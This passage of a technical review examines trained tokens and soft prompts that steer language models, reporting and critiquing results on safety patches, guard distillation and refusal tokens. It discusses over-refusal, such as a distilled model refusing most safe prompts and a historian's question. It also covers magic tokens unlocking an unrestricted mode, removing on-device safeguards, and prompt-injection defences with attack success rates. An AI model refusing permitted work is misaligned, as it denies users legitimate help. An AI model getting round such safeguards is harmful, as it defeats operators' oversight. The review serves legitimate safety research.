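| Aya-23-8B, toxic prompts | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity | 8.2 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Aya-23-8B, perplexity | 8.9 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 10.8 |

The patch works far better than the written prompt and about as well as the safer model, but it reduces fluency more than the safer model does. The written prompt is a weak baseline because it consists only of "Generate safe responses", and the researchers describe the models as pretrained without safety modifications, so they may not follow instructions well.

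The benefit extended to ATTAQ, a dataset not used in training, where the share of toxic prompts fell from 75 per cent to zero for Llama-2, from 70.8 per cent to zero for Aya and from 58.3 to 16.7 per cent for Llama-3. All three patched models did better than their safer versions, though their perplexity was 42 to 62 per cent higher than the released models'. The ATTAQ test may have been very small, since all nine reported rates are multiples of one in 24, which would be unlikely with many more prompts.

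The gender bias test used prompts about people in professional settings. The patch reduced the share of sentences with a gendered word from 40–44 per cent to zero on Llama-2-7B and two Vicuna models. A second measure compares the probabilities of male and female words, whether or not the model writes them. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when all the probability is on one side. On Llama-2-7B it fell from 0.81 to 0.60, which is still an 80 to 20 split. The patch therefore stops the model from writing "he" or "she" but leaves much of the underlying imbalance.

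The examples in the paper also show a drawback that perplexity doesn't measure. The patched Vicuna-7B continued a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting with almost the same text, starting with "is very social and outgoing". The text is fluent and free of gendered words, but it doesn't reflect the details in the prompt.

Arif and colleagues first made three models too compliant with harmful requests by training them on ordinary instructions. The models then gave unsafe answers to 68 to 70 per cent of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A written safety prompt reduced this to between 28 and 57 per cent, and the patch reduced it to zero.

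A model that refused everything would also score zero, and Arif and colleagues report no test of harmless requests. The perplexity figures for this experiment are doubtful too. For all three models, the patched and safer versions have identical values to four decimal places. Such a match is likely only if both versions gave exactly the same answers, but their wording differs slightly in the paper's examples, so someone may have copied one set of figures by mistake.

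A LoRA adapter reduced toxicity slightly more than a patch did. The highest toxicity score for each prompt averaged 0.78 with the original Llama-2-7B, 0.24 with the patch and 0.21 with the adapter, which has 40 million parameters. The adapter slowed generation by 24 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the patch. A developer could avoid the adapter's slowdown by merging it into the model's weights beforehand, but then could no longer switch it off for individual requests.

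Larger patches also reduced toxicity more, with scores of about 0.28 for 10 embeddings, 0.24 for 50 and 0.14 for 100. A single vector can make a model answer in French, but reducing toxicity seems to benefit from many more.

A patch doesn't replace safety retraining, because the vendor must first retrain a model to serve as the teacher or obtain equally good preference data. The vendor can then use the patch to quickly deliver much of the improvement to customers who still run the old model.

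### Can customers combine patches?

Arif and colleagues ran one test of combining safety patches, using a toxicity patch and a bias patch for Llama-2-7B, although Peng and colleagues wrote that earlier work did not explore such combinations. Arif and colleagues put a neutral separator token between the two patches and tried both orders. For comparison, they also trained a single patch of 100 embeddings for both purposes.

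| Patch | Toxicity score | Sentences with gendered words | Imbalance between male and female words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 34.0% | 0.70 |
| Toxicity only | 0.05 | 30.4% | 0.36 |
| Bias only | 0.05 | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| Toxicity, then bias | 0.04 | 5.6% | 0.48 |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0.06 | 28.0% | 0.66 |
| One patch for both | 0.11 | 12.4% | 0.25 |

The toxicity scores are weak evidence of whether the two patches work together, because the bias patch alone reduces toxicity as much as the toxicity patch does. The bias patch's own effect is a better test. The patch keeps most of that effect when it comes second, next to the prompt, and loses most of it when it comes first. *Tailor* found a similar advantage for the learned prompt nearer the text.

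Arif and colleagues conclude that simply joining patches works, but their results support this for only one of the two orders. They tested only one pair of patches on one model, so the results can't show what would happen if a vendor issued five or ten patches over a year. They list interference between larger numbers of patches as an open question.

### Distilling a guard model

A guard model reads the request and the finished answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is safe. If the probability is too low, the program replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. Running a second model takes extra memory and computing power, which are scarce on a phone, and the user may have to wait for the full answer before seeing any of it.

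*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts*, a 2025 workshop paper by Alfarra, Kianfar and colleagues, proposed training a soft prompt to imitate the main model and its guard together. A larger study from June 2026, *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, compares this method with others on four models with 1 to 3 billion weights each, compressed for use on phones. Each soft prompt has 100 embeddings.

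#### Two ways to measure the distance

Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the guarded system gives response $r$, and $q(r)$ the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives it. The total variation distance between them is

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_r |p(r) - q(r)|$$

If this distance is 0.05, the two systems' rates of unsafe responses differ by at most 5 percentage points. The same limit applies to any other yes-or-no property of the responses. A small KL divergence also limits the difference, but less tightly.

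The total variation distance is hard to minimise directly, so the researchers use a related loss. For each training prompt, the original model writes an answer $y$, and the guard gives a probability $\alpha$ that it is safe. With $r_0$ as the fixed refusal, the loss is

$$-\alpha \min\Big(0,\ \ln\frac{q(y)}{\alpha}\Big) - (1-\alpha)\min\Big(0,\ \ln\frac{q(r_0)}{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

The first term preserves answers that the guard rates as safe, and the second trains the model to refuse the others. Suppose the guard assigns an answer a 90 per cent probability of being safe. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 1 per cent, the second term is about 0.23. At 10 per cent the term reaches zero, so training stops making refusal more likely.

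The KL objective has no such cut-off, although it is also lowest when the two systems match. This difference may partly explain why the two methods perform so differently on harmless requests. The table shows the share of 2,000 safe prompts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused.

| System | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.3% |
| Model with guard | 35.9% |
| Soft prompt, total variation | 36.1% |
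| Soft prompt, KL divergence | 84.6% |

The two soft prompts had similar safety scores on HarmBench, so that score alone would not have shown that one of them makes the model refuse most safe requests. Even with the better soft prompt, the model refuses more than a third of them, about as many as the guarded system it imitates. The safe requests come from a dataset built for safety research, so the model probably refuses a smaller share of everyday questions.

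One of the study's examples of success is also debatable. With the soft prompt, the model refused to explain how people distributed pirated films 25 years ago and what obstacles they faced, which a historian might reasonably ask.

#### How close does it come to a guard?

On HarmBench, adding a guard raised the 1-billion-weight Llama model's share of safe responses from 71 to 99 per cent. The study reports that the soft prompt improved safety by 20 per cent on the 3-billion-weight Llama model and on Gemma2-2B. Against a well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety training), the soft prompt raised the 3-billion-weight Llama's share of safe responses from 37 to 77 per cent.

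The gains depend heavily on which model judges the responses. The teacher was a small version of Llama Guard 3, and a larger version of the same guard did the scoring. When Granite Guardian, a guard from another family, did the scoring instead, the smaller Llama model already scored 92.3 per cent without the soft prompt and 98.3 per cent with it. The larger one went from 95.8 to 98.5 per cent. Part of the original gain may therefore reflect agreement with Llama Guard rather than safety that any judge would detect.

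The saving in computation is clearer. For the smaller Llama model, each generated token takes 2.15 billion operations with the model alone, 2.35 billion with the soft prompt and 4.60 billion with a guard model. The soft prompt increases memory use by less than 1 per cent, while the guard increases it by 30 to 100 per cent.

However, a soft prompt can't do everything a guard model does. A soft prompt has to influence the model while it writes the answer, whereas a guard checks the finished answer and can replace it if a harmless-looking request has led to something unsafe.

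#### Adapters and steering vectors

The researchers trained LoRA adapters and steering vectors with the same total variation loss. They tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each training step, on two Llama models. Soft prompts gave the safest responses at every rate, in some cases beating adapters by more than 20 percentage points. Steering vectors made the smaller model slightly safer but the larger one less safe.

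The result for adapters seems to conflict with that of Arif and colleagues, whose adapter did slightly better than their patch. Adapter size may explain the difference. In the guard study, the adapters had only as many trained numbers as the soft prompts, while Arif and colleagues gave theirs about 200 times as many. Soft prompts may work better than adapters when both have few trained numbers. The steering vector had even fewer, since the researchers trained a single vector for one layer and compared it with 100 embeddings. Their conclusion that steering vectors lack the capacity for this task may hold for one vector but not for several.

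### Strengthening a written safety instruction

A developer can also improve a written safety instruction by training its embeddings. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, tried this with a single sentence that tells Gemma 3 1B to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Their loss strengthens the instruction's effect on the model's internal states for harmful requests and weakens it for harmless ones, with a weight that balances the two aims.

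| Instruction | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Written | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| Written, then trained | about 10% | about 15.5% |

The written sentence halves the number of successful harmful requests but raises wrongful refusals by eight percentage points. Training the embeddings removes about half of that increase and makes the model somewhat safer. When training gave too little weight to harmless requests, fewer than 2 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, but the model refused more than half of the harmless ones.

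The improvement is modest and rests on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test requests. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the strongest of 11 candidates. The margins of error, nearly three points either way, cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same requests. Results on other test sets were uneven, and all the models came from the Gemma family. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction's wording doesn't limit what it can achieve, even in a model this small.

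### Switches trained into the weights

The methods described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Developers willing to retrain a model can train it to follow safety settings.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B to begin each answer with a new token that means either "refuse" or "respond". Before answering, the model calculates a probability for the refusal token, and the program inserts that token if the probability is above a threshold set by the operator. The operator can adjust this threshold gradually, whereas a steering token is either present or absent.

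In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model corrects the user and says that H. G. Wells wrote it, but with a high threshold it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

Lowering the threshold for a single refusal token to 0.1 increased refusals of every kind, including wrongful ones, which rose from about 13 to 23 per cent. Separate tokens for five kinds of refusal gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for only two of them raised correct refusals from 85 to 90 per cent for one kind and from 86 to 94 per cent for the other, while wrongful refusals stayed at about 12 per cent.

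The token doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In 46 of 323 cases, the model began with the token for responding but then refused. Training on harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones also mattered, as it did for López-Ávila and colleagues. Without the tokens, adding such examples cut wrongful refusals from 32 to 18 per cent.

*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* uses magic tokens to switch a model between three modes. One gives safe and helpful answers, one refuses risky requests, and one answers without safety limits so that developers can test for weaknesses. Each mode's token is a random string of characters that the server adds to the system prompt. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer each training prompt in all three modes, then retrained it on those answers.

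The resulting model's safety score fell by 3.8 per cent under attacks meant to get round its rules, compared with an average of 21.5 per cent for the other models in the study. A safe and helpful answer gets full marks and a refusal gets half, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The researchers scored the answers with their own classifier, which agreed with manual review in 97.5 per cent of 2,540 cases.

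Unlike steering tokens, magic tokens depend on secrecy, because they are ordinary text and someone who learned the string for the unrestricted mode might be able to type it. The developer would then have to retrain the model to change the string, or filter it out of every request. The researchers distinguish their method from "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers for harmful behaviour, because they intend operators to use the strings in secure, auditable settings. But that distinction depends on how people use the model, and its weights still contain the unrestricted mode.

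### Who holds the switch?

If a program leaves out a soft prompt, it runs the original model unchanged. Whether this is useful or dangerous depends on who controls the program.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses learned tokens to protect a model from instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email. The model's provider trains five embeddings that make the model ignore such instructions, and each application developer decides whether to insert them. An assistant that reads strangers' emails needs them, while one that handles only trusted text can omit them and avoid even a small loss of quality.

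With the five embeddings in place, hidden instructions succeeded 0.24 per cent of the time on average across four models in the largest test, which had more than 31,000 examples. The rate was 0.20 to 0.51 per cent for defences that retrain the model, and above 11 per cent for written warnings and other removable defences. Against much stronger, automatically optimised attacks, the embeddings lowered the success rate from 95.2 to 48.8 per cent.

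In this setting, the attacker controls only the outside text, and the developer and user both want protection. A removable safeguard can therefore replace retraining for many purposes, because the person who could remove it has no reason to. Chen and colleagues explicitly separate this from the problem of malicious users.

A removable safeguard can also restrain a malicious user if the model runs on the operator's server and the server adds the embeddings, as in MOSAIC. Jain and colleagues likewise note that a service can filter out users' attempts to insert the token for responding.

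The protection is weaker when the model runs on the user's equipment. A soft prompt on a phone protects an ordinary user from unsafe answers, but someone who controls the phone's software could remove it, just as they could disable a separate guard model. A vendor that sends a policy patch also depends on each customer to install it. Trained embeddings can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a service that accepts embeddings from its users takes a risk that a text-only service avoids.

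A soft prompt is therefore a poor substitute for safety training in a model that anyone can download. People with the weights can also undo safety training by training the model again, but every copy at least starts with the safeguards.

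## Does the model keep its abilities while the tokens are in use?

Without the tokens, a frozen model works exactly as before, but only a test with the tokens in the input can show whether it keeps its abilities while they are in use. Peng and colleagues argue that MOSAIC preserves general ability because the model stays frozen, and Radevski and colleagues write that freezing the weights prevents the model from collapsing. But activation steering with CAA also leaves the weights frozen, and it reduced Qwen3-8B's answers to broken text. Policy patches, which are also trained inputs to a frozen model, raised perplexity.

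### How much damage one vector can do

*Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* reports such a test on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. Each learned token replaces a prompt of about 1,600 tokens that contains worked examples. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of four frozen models solved.

| What comes before the problem | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
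|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.0 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| Full written prompt | 43.6 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Token trained to recite the prompt | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 64.2 |
| Token trained on reference answers | 31.8 | 59.8 | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| Token trained by self-distillation | 40.9 | 72.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| Token trained by the paper's full method | 43.0 | 74.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 |

A single steering token lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 70 per cent to 3 per cent. That token was trained only to make the model recite a text, so the model probably recited when it should have calculated. The token trained on reference answers is more worrying, because it was trained for the right purpose and still lowered the same model's score by ten points.

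Self-distillation, the method Radevski and colleagues use, did much less harm. The model scored higher than it did with no prompt in three cases and about one point lower in the fourth. This is encouraging for steering tokens, but these tokens were trained using a maths prompt and maths questions. The results don't show whether a token for French or for short answers would make a model worse at maths.

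The damage can also vary between training runs. Five training runs of one variant, which combined distillation with recitation, scored 7.0, 7.2, 19.0, 35.0 and 41.1 per cent on the smallest model. The full method stayed between 42.7 and 43.1 per cent. With an unstable recipe, a good result for one token is weak evidence that the next token produced by the same program will also be good.

### Multiple-choice questions with safety rules active

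Peng and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one, two and three safety rules active. They trained one adapter on example answers and another on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: 1, 2 and 3 rules | Llama-3.2-3B: 1, 2 and 3 rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 55.2 | 50.7 |
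| Control tokens | 55.1, 55.2, 55.1 | 49.8, 50.1, 49.4 |
| Adapter, example answers | 54.7, 54.4, 54.7 | 49.2, 48.7, 49.0 |
| Adapter, pairs of answers | 54.9, 54.2, 54.9 | 48.9, 49.2, 49.1 |
| Written rules | 53.4, 52.9, 52.7 | 48.9, 48.5, 47.2 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Because the model answers the same questions each time, what matters is how many answers change between right and wrong. If that happens on a share $c$ of $n$ questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two scores is roughly

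$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}$$

Peng and colleagues report neither number. MMLU's standard test set has about 14,000 questions. If they used all of it, the margin would be 0.5 points if a tenth of the answers changed and 0.7 points if a fifth did. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a more cautious margin of 1.2 points.

The control tokens lower the larger model's score by at most 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. They lower the smaller model's score by 0.6 to 1.3 points. A real loss of about one point is likely there, though only the largest of the three drops exceeds the cautious margin. Written rules lower scores by 1.8 to 3.5 points, which is more than any of these margins. On the larger model, the tokens score 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than the first adapter, but that difference could be noise.

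All of this depends on how many questions the test used. If it used a sample of 1,000 and a tenth of the answers changed, the margin of error would be about 2 points, and none of the losses with control tokens would be distinguishable from chance.

A model's MMLU score could also stay the same with the tokens active even if the model answered different questions correctly. In their test on hallucinations, Sastre and Rosá got almost the same totals from the negated token and from the full definitions, but the two prompts often led to different outcomes on the same question.

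A loss in one subject could also barely change the total MMLU score. One of MOSAIC's rules covers sex, and MMLU's human sexuality subject makes up about 1 per cent of the questions. If the rule made the model get all of them wrong, the total would drop by only about half a point. Peng and colleagues don't give scores by subject.

They also don't describe how the model gave its answers. Many MMLU tests only check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, without having it write anything. A model that would have begun its answer with "Sorry" can still get full marks on such a test, so the MMLU scores cannot replace the measurements of over-refusal.

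MOSAIC's training probably helps protect the model's knowledge, because it penalises control tokens for changing answers to requests that no active rule covers. But Peng and colleagues report no MMLU scores for tokens trained without this penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

### Ratings of the composed answers

Radevski and colleagues had Qwen3-30B rate answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They told it to assume that each answer followed the user's demands and to judge it accordingly, for example by not penalising brevity under a 50-word limit. The table shows the average ratings for Qwen3-8B's answers.

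| Method | Rating, pairs | Rating, triples |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| LM-Steer | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Merged adapters | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Tokens joined end to end | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Written instructions | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Tokens with the composition token | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Hybrid | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The ratings are good evidence that the tokens do no severe damage. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because nonsense can pass a program's checks for letter case and length if it is in lower case and under 50 words.

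The evidence is much weaker for smaller losses, because the judge rated only answers that met every demand. If a token made the model ramble on difficult questions, the rambling answers would break the word limit and be left out of the average. On unseen triples, about 40 per cent of the answers with tokens failed to meet every demand. If those answers deserved a 3, the average over all answers would be about 4.1 instead of 4.9. For written instructions it would be about 4.0, so leaving out failed answers doesn't favour tokens over instructions on this model. It hides losses in both, especially where few answers pass.

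Using Qwen3-30B as the judge could favour the tokens, because it also wrote the answers used to train them. A model may give higher scores to text in its own style, and training may have moved the answers produced with the tokens towards that style. Written instructions don't have this advantage, so equal scores could hide a small loss of quality with the tokens. The scale also leaves little room for differences, since an average of 4.9 could mean that nine answers in ten got a 5 and the tenth got a 4.

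The judge also had no reference answer, so it could miss a confident factual error. It may be lenient about relevance too. In two of the paper's 19 examples of successful steering, the question is how to structure a follow-up email, and the model writes one instead of explaining how. Ratings of every answer by people, or by a model from another family, would be more convincing.

### Other instructions in the same prompt

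A token may make a model neglect the rest of the prompt even if it doesn't affect the model's knowledge. Sastre and Rosá's recasting token seems to have caused little such neglect, since the model still asked its follow-up question in 98 per cent of replies, far more often than with the full definitions in the prompt. In one example, a pupil correctly says that a girl is 14. With the definitions, the model replies "She's fourteen years old" and stops, while with the token it remarks that this is a young age and asks whether she is in high school.

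Sastre and Rosá counted follow-up questions only for these two prompts, so there is no figure for the model without either. Even if the model alone would have asked a question every time, the token lowered that rate by at most two percentage points.

The token interfered with the instruction to correct only mistakes, but the ordinary word "recasting" interfered more. The model corrected 54 per cent of the pupils' faultless answers with the token and 70 per cent with the word, compared with 8 per cent when the prompt didn't mention correction. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from asking for recasting, not from using a trained vector to ask for it.

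The results for the hallucination token support the same conclusion. The model lost some correct answers when the token was negated, but it lost slightly more with the equivalent written instruction. Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one measures the loss of ability caused by the behaviour and the token together. To isolate the loss caused by the token itself, a developer has to compare the token with a written instruction for the same behaviour.

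### The trade-off between control and quality

Research on activation steering suggests what such tests might find. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers towards a topic, a sentiment, toxicity or a level of difficulty. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights and varied the steering vector's strength from −5 to 5.

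Quality fell substantially when the steering strength went beyond about 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the requested property, such as happy events not in the source. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the steering direction. Steering for sentiment led to more invented facts than steering for readability, and quality fell less in larger models.

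Written prompts barely affected quality, but in small models they usually gave weaker control than steering. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of news summaries by the 1-billion-weight Llama model was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that encouraged optimism. Adding steering to the neutral prompt raised the average to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

Braun and colleagues found the best balance by combining a prompt with moderate steering. On a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Adding the prompt worsened the damage at high strengths, so the advantage comes from needing less steering.

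Radevski and colleagues tested behaviours that concern only the form of an answer, which are probably less likely to make the model invent facts. A token for an upbeat tone might be riskier. If it made the model invent good news, the model would still pass a test that measured only tone.

Steering tokens may damage a model's abilities less than strong activation steering, which often acts on every word of the answer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares ways of steering whether a model relies on its memory or on the text it is given. When the rival methods acted on all tokens, MMLU scores collapsed at their best settings, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. Zhu and Zhu limited steering to a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control and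 preserved more general ability than continuous steering, sometimes when only one position was steered. A steering token placed after the prompt also enters at one position, although the model can attend to it throughout the answer. Neither study tested trained input tokens.

### Abilities that still need testing

Neither Radevski and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested multi-step reasoning, coding, tool use or long answers with their steering tokens active. Both cut answers off at 256 tokens, which is too short for most programs and reports. No one seems to have published tests of coding or tool use with steering tokens.

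Steering tokens could cause different problems in coding, tool use and long answers. A token for lower case could break a program in which capital letters matter. A token for French could make the model translate a field name that a tool expects in English. In a long answer, the token's share of attention may shrink as the text grows, or small changes in wording may add up.

A sufficient test would give the model the same tasks in three conditions: with no steering, with the written instruction and with the token. The most useful tasks are those whose results don't depend on the behaviour being steered. A maths problem has the same numerical answer in French as in English, so a program can check the number whatever the language. If the model does worse with the French token than with "Answer in French", the token is the cause. For code, a program can run what the model writes. For summaries,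 a judge would need the source text to spot invented facts.

Evaluators should have the model write out its answers, and should include answers that break the requested format in the scoring. They should also report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If a tenth of the answers change in one direction or the other, a test needs nearly 8,000 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point loss. GSM8K's standard test set, with about 1,300 problems, is too small to detect a loss of that size reliably.

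Developers would also have to test the tokens in the combinations they plan to use, because the MMLU results cover no more than three rules at a time. They should train each token several times and test every version, because the GSM8K scores varied so much between training runs.

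## Do learned tokens carry over to new tasks and other models?

A token that passes these tests has passed them on one model, with one collection of prompts. Developers will often want to use it more widely, such as using a French token with new questions, on a different task like summarising reports, in the next release of the same model, or in a different model. Success at one of these four kinds of transfer is weak evidence about the others.

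Studies of steering tokens mostly test them on new prompts. Radevski and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both used new questions from the same datasets as their training questions. Arif and colleagues ran a somewhat harder test and found that their policy patches also reduced toxicity on ATTAQ, a dataset not used in training.

### From one task to another

A token that makes a model answer in French could in principle accompany any task, because the rest of the prompt specifies the task. Research on transfer between tasks has used soft prompts that must convey the task themselves, such as classifying film reviews. This research is therefore a better guide to whether a token for an alcohol rule could be reused for tobacco than to whether a French token works on summaries.

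In *SPoT* ("soft prompt transfer"), Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) trained a prompt of 100 embeddings on one task and used it as the starting point for training a prompt on another. They tried 160 pairs of tasks on a T5 model with 220 million weights. Starting from the best prompt for each task raised the average score on ten small tasks from 74.7 to 80.7. The 80.7 is optimistic because they chose the best of 48 prompts for each task using the same data they used to measure the score.

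They also looked for a way to choose a starting prompt with less computation. They trained a prompt briefly on the new task and compared its embeddings with those of the 48 older prompts at the same early stage of training. Starting from the finished version of the most similar prompt gave an average score of 76.7, and trying the 15 most similar gave 80.0. A prompt trained on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, was often a good starting point. On a similar task with only 250 training examples, it raised the score from 92.7 to 97.0.

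On SuperGLUE, Vu and colleagues report a gain of 10.1 points for the same T5 model, but the baseline had much less training on the target tasks. When the baseline was trained equally long on those tasks, the gain was 6.6 points, from 66.6 to 73.2. SPoT also retrains the prompt for every new task, so it shows that an old prompt can be a good starting point, but not that it works unchanged.

*On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested prompts unchanged on 17 tasks of six types. A prompt trained on one sentiment task generally worked on other sentiment tasks. Sometimes it did better than a prompt trained on the target task, especially when the original task had more data. Prompts used on a different type of task were usually no better than random embeddings. The main exceptions were prompts for question answering and summarising,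 which worked to some extent on sentiment tasks in the largest T5 model.

#### Adding and subtracting prompts

Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, tried to separate what a prompt learns from where its training began. They subtracted the starting embeddings from the trained ones:

$$\tau = \mathbf{P}_{\text{trained}} - \mathbf{P}_{\text{start}}$$

They then added $\tau$ to a different random starting point. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on eight language-understanding tasks was 89.7 with the new starting points and 89.6 with the original ones. T5-base gave similar results on most tasks, but its score for sorting questions by topic fell from 95.5 to 26.5.

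The result for Llama may be due to the model receiving nearly the same prompt as before. The new prompt differs from the trained one only by the difference between the two starting points, which is relatively small if training moves the embeddings a long way. Comparing the length of $\tau$ with the length of the starting embeddings would test this explanation.

Belanec and colleagues also added the vectors for two tasks to make one prompt for both, testing 55 pairs on T5-base. Most pairs of yes-or-no classification tasks kept their performance on both tasks, while some other pairs kept it on only one. The sums were also useful as starting points for new tasks, but hardly better than a single well-chosen prompt. Without further training, the sum scored 71.5 on one inference task, compared with 70.4 for the better of its two parts, and 79.2 on another, compared with 79.5.

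Adding a French vector to a vector for short answers would be a simple alternative to a composition token, and the sum would take up only one row of the input. But these experiments tested each task separately, so they don't show whether a sum can make a single answer meet two demands. Belanec and colleagues leave two ideas to future work: subtracting a task's vector to make a model unlearn the task, and moving the vectors to other models.

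### Why a vector cannot simply be copied

An embedding has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B, so a token trained for one doesn't fit into the other. Equal sizes would not be enough, because the first number in one model's embeddings may have a different role from the first number in another's.

In an invented example, each embedding has only two numbers. Model B is a copy of model A in which a developer has rotated every embedding a quarter turn clockwise, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(y, -x)$.

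| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "French" | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Embedding of "short" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Token that makes the model answer in French | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.9) |

The developer has also adjusted B's weights to cancel the rotation. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the rotation and $\mathbf{W}$ is a matrix that multiplies an embedding $\mathbf{e}$ in model A, then B uses $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}^\top$ instead:

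$$(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}^\top)(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{e}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{e}$$

With similar adjustments in the later layers, the two models give the same answer to every written prompt.

Suppose the developer copies A's French token, (0.9, 0.2), into B. Its cosine similarity in B is 0.98 with "short" and −0.22 with "French", so B would probably give a short answer in English. The token has a different effect because B uses different directions for "short" and "French" than A does.

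Separately trained models start from different random numbers and need not end up with the same coordinates. With thousands of dimensions, a copied vector would rarely land near another word's vector as it does here. It would more likely be almost at right angles to every word's vector, and its effects would be unpredictable. Real models also differ in their training data, layers and vocabulary, and no rotation can undo those differences.

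### Translating a prompt for another model

Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, found that learned prompts work badly when copied from one model to another. They used older models that fill in a missing word, and trained prompts of five embeddings for 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's place of birth. Prompts trained directly on each model gave the right answer 41 to 52 per cent of the time. Prompts copied between BERT and RoBERTa models with embeddings of equal size were right 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the time in three cases and 6.3 per cent in the fourth.

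#### Trained projectors

Su and colleagues had earlier tried to translate prompts with a projector, a small neural network that takes a prompt for one model and produces a prompt for another. They translated prompts from RoBERTa-large, which has 330 million weights, to a T5 model with 11 billion. When they trained the projector to reproduce the numbers in a prompt already trained on T5, it worked for that prompt's task, but on other tasks it did no better than random prompts. It did better when they trained it to improve T5's performance on a task.

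The table shows T5's accuracy with two projectors of this second kind, one trained on laptop reviews and the other on MNLI.

| Task | Random prompt | Prompt trained on T5 | Projector trained on laptop reviews | Projector trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: IMDB | 49.7% | 96.5% | 82.9% | 49.7% |
| Sentiment: SST-2 | 49.0% | 97.4% | 89.3% | 48.8% |
| Sentiment: restaurants | 17.0% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 17.0% |
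| Inference: QNLI | 49.3% | 95.2% | 50.7% | 82.7% |
| Inference: SNLI | 31.9% | 93.4% | 33.6% | 88.2% |

Su and colleagues conclude that a projector generalises to tasks of the same type as the one used to train it. But the pattern in the table could also appear if the projector weren't translating prompts at all. A projector that ignored its input and always produced a good T5 prompt for laptop reviews would probably also work for films and restaurants, since prompts transfer between sentiment tasks within one model. It would fail on inference tasks. Giving the projector random embeddings as input would show how much of the result depends on the original prompt.

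Starting from a projected prompt also sped up further training on T5. With the MNLI projector, training on the three inference tasks reached the accuracy of ordinary prompt training 18 to 30 times faster. Training was also 18 times faster on SST-2, even though the projected prompt had performed no better than chance on that task before this training. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from generally better initial values, such as embeddings of a suitable size, rather than from knowledge of the task.

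#### Shared words as landmarks

Wu and colleagues' method needs no examples of the task and no gradients through the new model's layers. A rotation changes the coordinates of vectors but not the angles between them. In the two-dimensional example, A's French token has a similarity of 0.98 with "French" and 0.22 with "short". If the developer searches B for a vector with the same similarities, the result points in the direction of (0.2, −0.9), the right token for B.

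The researchers do this with thousands of words that both models have in their vocabularies, which they call anchors. They describe a trained embedding $\mathbf{v}$ by its similarity to each anchor $\mathbf{a}_j$:

$$r(\mathbf{v}) = \big(\cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{a}_1), \dots, \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{a}_k)\big)$$

They then search for an embedding in the new model whose similarities match this list as closely as possible. Cosine similarity ignores length, so they rescale the result to the typical length of the new model's word embeddings.

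The table shows accuracy on the factual questions for prompts trained on RoBERTa-base, the best source model. "Nearest words" means replacing each trained embedding with the closest word in the vocabulary. The projector in this comparison learned from the embeddings of shared words, not from a task.

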